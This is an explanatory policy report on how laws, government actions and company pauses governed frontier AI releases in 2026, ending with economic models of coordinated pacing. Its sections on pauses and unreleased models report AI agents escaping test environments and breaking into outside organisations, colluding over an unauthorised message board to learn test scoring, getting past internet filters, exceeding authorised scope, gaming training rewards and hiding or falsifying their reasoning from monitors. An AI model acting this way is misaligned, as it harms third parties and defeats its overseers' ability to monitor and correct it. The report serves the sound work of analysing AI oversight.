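OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause by early December 2026. In November, it wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face attack and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Anthropic had warned that it might abandon commitments its rivals did not match, and it came closer to using a competitor exception when it dropped its promise to pause. But it rewrote the rule for all its future models, whereas OpenAI's clause would allow a narrower adjustment.

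Rivals may still have influenced particular releases. OpenAI's advisory group could have accepted weaker safeguards because a competitor's model was already available, or Meta could have rated a model below Critical for the same reason. In either case, the company would not have invoked a competitor clause, and outsiders might never learn how much the competitor's model had affected the decision.

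## What can governments require or block before a release?

By December 2026, laws in the European Union and several American states required frontier developers to publish safety information, assess their models' risks or, from a later date, undergo audits. Developers cannot change these requirements as they can their own safety frameworks. None of the laws required developers to get government permission before releasing a model. Governments could still limit a release by other means, and the US government did so twice in June 2026.

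### Laws that require publication

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, by the day they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. Covered developers can therefore no longer publish their results six weeks after the release, as xAI did with Grok 4. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

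SB 53 also legally requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Vague rules are also hard to enforce. For example, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken its rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

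Lawmakers in both states had earlier tried to go further. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, then dropped it in later amendments.

The penalties are small for a leading developer. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July 2026, so a $1 million penalty would equal about eight minutes of revenue. These laws probably influence a release mainly through how customers, investors and journalists use the published information.

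### Laws that require an audit

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028 as a check on what companies publish about themselves. An audit could reveal that a developer tests its models badly or ignores its own framework. However, the law does not require an audit before any particular release, and a company that releases a model every seven weeks would release about seven between audits.

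California passed two laws on outside checks of AI in 2026. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification was voluntary, and the bill encouraged it through that protection rather than fines. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to enrol with the state and set rules to keep them independent of the companies they audit. Neither bill, as introduced, let an auditor block a release. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, which would be in 2027 for these two.

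Congress could override all these state laws but had not done so by December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the main federal bill was still being reworked. President Trump had signed an order against state AI rules in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's law. Three months later, his administration was asking Congress to override the state laws, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

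### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists these duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including with deliberate attempts to misuse it
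- assess and reduce the risks
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack

Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from any of this. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transitional period.

In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. Meta refused in July 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

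Under the safety chapter, a developer decides before release whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable, as it does under its own framework. But it also normally sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, so a regulator can examine its reasoning.

The Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

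The Act bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, which favours a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, less than a day's revenue at its July pace. In 2027 the limit will be at least about $1 billion, because the company's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

It is less clear how far the Commission can act before a release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes a power to evaluate models before release. But some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the site that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market,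 as happened with Hugging Face. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as use, which could support a wider reading. No court appears to have settled the question.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents AI developers in the EU. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries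 of their training data. Developers can be fined for misleading answers.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had left test environments and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November.

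Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not fined either company or restricted a model.

AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it was clear that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough. She added that companies should not put their own systems on the market if they consider them very dangerous.

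The Commission works much more slowly than the companies it supervises. Five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, the Commission had still not opened formal proceedings. By comparison, the median model to top Epoch's index keeps its lead for only about seven weeks. The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

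### How Washington limited releases in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks developers to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. A classified test of cyber abilities determines which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

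Review of new models under Trump's AI safety order is voluntary. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to a clause quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had finished the detailed procedure by 3 August but did not describe its contents.

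By then the government had already intervened against two developers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards. Amazon then reportedly found a way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic could not tell citizens from other users, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

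The Center for AI Safety describes the restrictions as export controls. Such controls can cover foreigners inside the United States as well as sales abroad, which may explain why the order's restrictions depended on citizenship. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models did. This marginal-risk argument did not prevent the restriction.

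Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, this time apparently without a legal order. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. The Commerce Department approved the public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, according to *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week*.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
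|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A directive under export controls | A request |
| Start | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at the first preview |
| Who had access | Nobody at first; about 100 companies and agencies regained Mythos 5 on 26 June | About 20 approved organisations |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days |
| Outcome | Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with a new system to detect jailbreaks | Public release on 9 July |

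The request to OpenAI was formally voluntary, but the government had just forced a rival's models off the market. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, described developers as "voluntold" to cooperate. Altman reportedly wrote to OpenAI's staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

The delays were short but damaging in a close race, since 13 days is more than a quarter of a typical lead. The government also kept some influence afterwards. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on future releases and to report malicious activity, as recorded in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

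These interventions came far faster than anything the Commission had done, but developers had no public criteria to test their models against beforehand. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list of organisations approved for GPT-5.6 was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. It quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about "ad hoc opaque politicized decisions". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the action against Anthropic reflected hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security.

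The restriction on Anthropic more likely came from a general worry about cyberattacks than from hostility toward the company, because OpenAI faced a similar restriction two weeks later without a dispute like Anthropic's with the Defense Department. The suspicion of hostility did have some basis. Tom's Hardware reports that the department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic had sued to overturn the label. Both developers asked for a more predictable process.

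### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chip-maker Nvidia, while Amodei, Zuckerberg and Brockman represented Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

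1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

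The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The accord also names no common auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose an auditor that suits it, so two companies that pass may have met very different standards.

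The outside auditor assesses a company's controls, but none of the four layers requires the company to wait for the result before releasing a model. The board committee comes closest to holding up a release, because it must make sure problems are fixed. OpenAI's board could already reverse a release decision, so this layer adds less there than it might at other companies.

### A release on 1 December 2026

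Suppose an American developer with revenue above $500 million released a closed model worldwide on 1 December 2026. The developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model and had signed both the European code and the accord.

| Rule | What it required that day | Could it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, security and incident reports | Not by refusing approval, which the Act does not require; the Commission could restrict or recall the model in the EU |
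| California SB 53 | A published framework and a report on the model | No; fines afterwards |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, if they took effect on the usual date | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No safety publication until 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No audit until 2028 | No |
| June executive order | Nothing; the developer could offer the government 30 days' access | No |
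| US export controls | Compliance with any directive | In effect yes, as with Fable 5 |
| White House Accord | Four layers of control, as a voluntary commitment | No |

Only the Commission and the US government could have halted the release, and neither had to approve it first. The Commission would have needed evidence of a serious risk and, judging by its past pace, would probably have imposed a restriction well after launch. The developer could also have skipped the EU and accepted the lost sales. The US government could have acted within days, but an order like the one against Fable 5 would not have covered American citizens. A developer able to verify its users' citizenship might therefore have kept serving Americans.

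If the developer had published the weights instead, its legal duties would have been much the same, but an order issued three days later would have achieved little because people could already have copied the model. A government can effectively limit an open release only before it happens, when the laws in the table give it the least power.

### Do release rules protect the largest companies?

A common objection to such rules is that they burden small companies more than large ones. When OpenAI called in June 2026 for mandatory testing before release, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that it had business motives as well as real concern about safety. The article argued that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. In ABC News' *Anthropic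 and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press they thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

The arithmetic supports part of this objection. A hypothetical audit costing $5 million would take 1 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company earning $500 million, but less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's. A review period can also help the company that is ahead. If customers spend $100 million a week on the best model available, a 30-day review of a challenger's better model leaves about $430 million with the current leader. The leader's own next model would face the same wait, but a company with a good product already on sale can wait more easily.

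Supporters of the laws can reply that most small companies are exempt. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the draft federal bill of June 2026 used the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Publication also costs little for a company that already writes system cards. The reply is weaker in Europe, where the systemic-risk threshold depends on computing power, so a start-up with a large training run and no revenue can face the full duties.

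The exemption also covers small developers that build dangerous models. If such a developer publishes the weights, its low revenue doesn't limit the harm. A threshold based on a model's abilities would address this better, but someone would have to test the model to know whether the rule applied.

The objection is strongest where officials choose who may use a model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the June order lets the government help select trusted partners but gives no selection criteria. During the GPT-5.6 preview, about 20 organisations had a better model than their competitors for 13 days, and other companies had no way to request access.

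## Have companies held models back when it cost them?

The limits the US government placed on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 each lasted less than three weeks. Developers have also held models back voluntarily. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, he told his staff to take the time they needed for testing. After nearly a week they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

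The delays of 2026 were longer, and several of them affected training or internal use as well as release.

### Pauses from April to September 2026

The table covers four of these cases. In August, OpenAI partly paused reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

| Developer and month | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
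| Anthropic, April | Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Public release | Restricted access | About two months, until the similar Fable 5 came out |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, then signs that Astra might be Critical | Some reinforcement learning, the largest planned training run, and Astra work without the new controls | Astra work that met the new requirements | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; until 28 August for the large run |
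| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by AI agents during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training, and releases | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent that got round internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Sales of released models | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards |

Amodei has said that by holding back its Mythos models, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan site hostile to his proposals, takes the quotation from Reuters. The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's sales. The restriction fell almost entirely in the second quarter of 2026, when the company grew much faster than it did in the third. Sales might have risen even faster if Mythos Preview had been open to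 everyone, so the growth rules out only a very large loss. Despite the restriction, a group on the chat service Discord reportedly got into the model on the first day.

Most of the later pauses can be traced to July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to a shared board, and noticed only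 after the attack.

The attack involved unreleased models and no customer had asked for it, so a stricter rule about release would not have prevented it. The pauses that followed were therefore mostly about training and testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

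OpenAI seems to have lost few sales from its two-week training pause, which Kahn (2026) reported on 18 August. It released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large training run, and quickly won business from Anthropic. The hold on the large run may cost it more, because that run was for later versions of Astra.

Anthropic's pauses in August came after it reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed, on 30 July, that Claude had broken into three organisations. It described the pauses in a post of 31 August and released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so the pauses did not stop it from competing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and said that serious preventive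 controls still seemed to be missing.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and had suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. The example suited his argument that companies can police themselves. Without the planned launch date, nobody outside Meta can work out how long the delay lasted or what it cost.

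OpenAI's September pause was the broadest of the year. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other work with its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but neither company appears to have quantified this.

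### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving it. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

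A model that exceeds its instructions is harder to manage after release than one that answers dangerous questions. A developer can filter requests for a working cyberattack and ban the people who make them. But when a model exceeds its instructions, the customer may have asked for something harmless, so a ban achieves nothing. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or monitor everything it did.

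Shelving the model was a sacrifice because OpenAI had already paid to train it. The timing was also poor, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, reportedly to counter Astra.

OpenAI still had other products to sell. Freedom Bunker reports that the company unveiled another model, GPT-6 Sol, minutes after Opus 5.5 came out, and in November it gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber. The original Astra also stayed on the market. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore cost OpenAI only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought in. At its July run rate, OpenAI took in roughly $770 million a week. If the new model had increased that by a hypothetical 5 per cent, nine weeks without it would have cost about $350 million, or less than 1 per cent of a year's revenue.

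OpenAI does not appear to have released the model by early December.

### Why an unreleased model can still do harm

A company that withholds a model from release can still use it to write software, look for security flaws or help build a successor. Withholding it protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but the model can still exceed its instructions on the company's own network or escape that network, and a thief can steal the weights.

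For *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report published on 24 November, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and recent ones had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

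Her sources described two technical problems. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a test, and a more capable model finds more ways to pass by cheating, including by getting around its safeguards. Second, the most advanced models now show less of the written reasoning that developers can check for cheating, and some have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

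Some employees thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One version would offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics without giving them the model itself. That would reduce misuse, but it would leave the most powerful models with staff who, on this account, do not know how to control them.

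An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic accepted the employees' main point. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

The sources were anonymous, and some may not have worked at either company. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show what share of the staff agrees with them. But two dozen sources is a large number for a report of this kind. The sources also feared that executives would put profits first. That prediction is harder to check than their description of the models.

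### Anthropic delays a training run

A company can temporarily avoid the risk of its next model being stolen or getting out of control by not training it yet. An Anthropic spokesperson mentioned such a delay to Axios, and Amodei announced it in full six days later.

His essay describes several measures, including a six-week delay in training and a separate pause on releases that has no fixed length. Some early coverage confused them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, says that Anthropic had paused the release of its latest model and gives the length of that pause as six weeks. The table draws on the CyberScoop article, Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

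| What Anthropic stopped or limited | What continued | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model, planned for November | Smaller-scale research and development | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | When its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, are good enough |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use | While Anthropic tested the model and strengthened its monitoring |
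| Research on future models using a newly trained frontier model | Safety and security work with the new model, once approved for internal use | 14 days after training; Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently raised the security and alignment standard it required before training a new generation of models, and did not yet meet it. He also says that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

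Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has used the extra time to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and that it is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Nolan reports that the first group moved indefinitely.

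The pause on releases may have been no more than three weeks old when Amodei announced it. On 9 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and given vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models up to then. The pause either began after that or did not cover those models.

The training delay will probably hurt Anthropic more than the release pause, but much of the harm will come later. If American developers are three months apart, six weeks is nearly half the gap. The loss looks smaller when measured in capability, since six weeks of progress at OpenAI's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is worth just under two points on Epoch's index.

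Anthropic also has to keep paying about $8.2 billion over six weeks under its contracts, which are mostly for computing. Most of that money is not wasted, because the same computers can serve customers, finish existing models and run smaller experiments.

The better a new model is at research, the more work Anthropic loses during the 14-day wait. If the model would make the company's research 10 per cent faster than the model it replaces, withholding it for 14 days would lose about a day and a half of work at the old pace. If it would double the speed of research, the company would lose 14 days of work at that pace. The loss is therefore small after an ordinary improvement and much larger after the kind of leap that Amodei is worried about. It is smaller in either case if Anthropic would have spent part of those two weeks testing the model anyway.

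### Rivals that kept releasing

Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, at first with restricted access. Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four Gemini 4 frontier models from mid-October, the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November. That count does not show how many were open to everyone. Google claims Neon ranks first on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

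Google had much the same reason to pause as its rivals. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of the model's hacking skills. Google does not appear to have announced a pause, though it may have changed its tests without saying so. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap in performance to self-improvement.

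Chinese developers were also releasing models. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Freedom Bunker puts it 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index.

It is too early to say whether Google or Moonshot gained customers because Anthropic and OpenAI held back. Anthropic had two new models that month. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Customers would notice the training delay only when Anthropic's next generation of models came out late, and by then the company might have made up some of the time.

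### Why did the companies hold back?

Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training out of concern for safety. The staff transfers are better evidence of that concern than the delay itself, because each person who leaves capability work slows future models for as long as they stay away, without giving customers any visible benefit. The limits on internal use also make poor publicity, since few outsiders would have known about them if Amodei had not mentioned them.

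Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explains why he will not stop altogether. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises to stop if he changes his mind about the last point. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that it doesn't always, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

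Anthropic may instead have had no use for a large pre-training run in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would spend the next few weeks on their post-training. This is plausible, because Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. But Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic had already disclosed, in its October prospectus, that it delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to describe the delay accurately. It may have had both motives, because a delay costs less when the computers have other work to do.

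Limited computing power is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company had already trained the model. Serving it to customers would still have taken capacity, but reports attribute the decision to the model's behaviour.

The pauses in August and September fit both fear of liability and concern for safety, so they cannot show which motive mattered more. Agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that one of them had used a password it found to become an administrator. The companies stopped the kinds of testing and training that could lead to more break-ins, and a company worried only about safety would have done the same.

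The White House mostly pushed the other way. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slower pace, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". But in June his administration had shown that it could take a model off the market, which gave developers a reason to fix problems before officials noticed them. Congress may have had more influence on Anthropic's timing. CyberScoop notes that the Democrats won the House in November and that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had named AI regulation as a top priority. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic's delay is due to end. Anthropic was asking for a law on pacing, so it had good reason to show that it could follow one.

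Critics also connect Anthropic's caution with its share sale. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days after the shares began trading. But Anthropic was preparing or completing the sale for most of those six months, so almost any announcement would have been close to some stage of the sale. It had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus, so investors could learn of the cost before they bought shares. It may still have wanted to repair its reputation, after protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. OpenAI was not about to sell shares to the public when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026.

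Anthropic has embedded outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They could check whether a large training run was scheduled for November and how the company used the computing power instead. In January, they could also compare its security with the standard it set. For now, Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress to start training.

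## Can rivals slow down together?

Anthropic decided on its own to delay training, while Google and Moonshot kept releasing models. If every leading developer slowed down at once, none would fall behind, but each could then gain by secretly speeding up. In autumn 2026, economists studied under what conditions companies would resist that temptation. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to arrange what they call pacing, which means slowing capability development enough for safety work to keep up, but not stopping it.

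### When pacing is worth more than racing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, which covers technical research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither company's capability is ahead of safety. Once the leader's capability is ahead, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the danger may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

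Until then, a company's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Both companies discount future profits at the rate r. Suppose they start level, exactly at the safety threshold, and face a constant yearly hazard λ whenever they are above it. Each company's future profits, divided by its current yearly profit, are then worth

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, staying level with safety
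- 1/(r − α + β + λ) if both race.

With invented values of r = 0.15, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ) years, so the two are equal when λ = 0.05.

| Yearly hazard (λ) | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
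| 0.15 | 5 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

The last column shows the equilibria, where neither company could do better by changing only its own behaviour. When λ is 0.10, both companies would be better off pacing, but they can get stuck racing. If one slows down from a tie, the other still sets the level of danger, so the slower company loses profit and gains no safety. Pacing can also last, because each company can threaten to race forever if the other breaks away. Which of the two happens depends on what each company expects the other to do.

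The boundaries at 0.05 and 0.15 come from the growth a company loses by slowing down. A company that slows alone to the speed of safety loses (1 − g)α, or 0.15. If both companies slow, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.05, because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. Between those boundaries, slowing down is worthwhile only if both companies do it. Above 0.15, a company that is ahead and level with safety does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

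Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and companies facing a hazard of 0.03 can now sustain pacing.

Pacing is harder if it starts late. If λ is 0.10 and both companies are already above the threshold, they have to pause while the danger continues, and each would rather race if safety needed more than about 3.2 years to catch up. If one company is ahead, pacing also requires it to give up its lead by waiting for its rival to catch up.

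### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that learn about a rival's model only when the rival releases it, instead of seeing its progress immediately. A company that cheats can then race unnoticed until it releases its first improved model. Its rival can retaliate by racing too, but the cheater keeps the lead it has built.

Companies can keep pacing despite a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's equation gives a maximum delay of about two and a half months when λ is 0.052, one year when it is 0.06, and nearly six years when it is 0.10. Companies won't keep pacing if λ is below 0.05, even with a very short delay, but at 0.15 or above they can pace however long the delay is.

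This gives embedded evaluators a second purpose. Besides looking for dangerous behaviour, they could tell rivals how far a company has got before it releases anything. But they can only do this if they are able to publish what they find. Anthropic made cuts to METR's November report, and a rival who read the published version would still have had to guess at much of the company's progress.

The model simplifies the race to two companies, which cannot speed up safety work by moving staff to it. In the version with hidden models, an AI model creates no danger before its release, an assumption that the attack on Hugging Face contradicts. But the companies also care only about profit, and they would find it easier to keep pacing if they cared about harm to everyone else too.

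### How much slower would a common rule be?

In Gan's simulation, the three companies take 18 months to finish if they race, and 69 months if they follow the common rule that maximises their joint value. The rule leaves almost no computing power for capability research, but the companies still finish because their total computing power doubles every six months.

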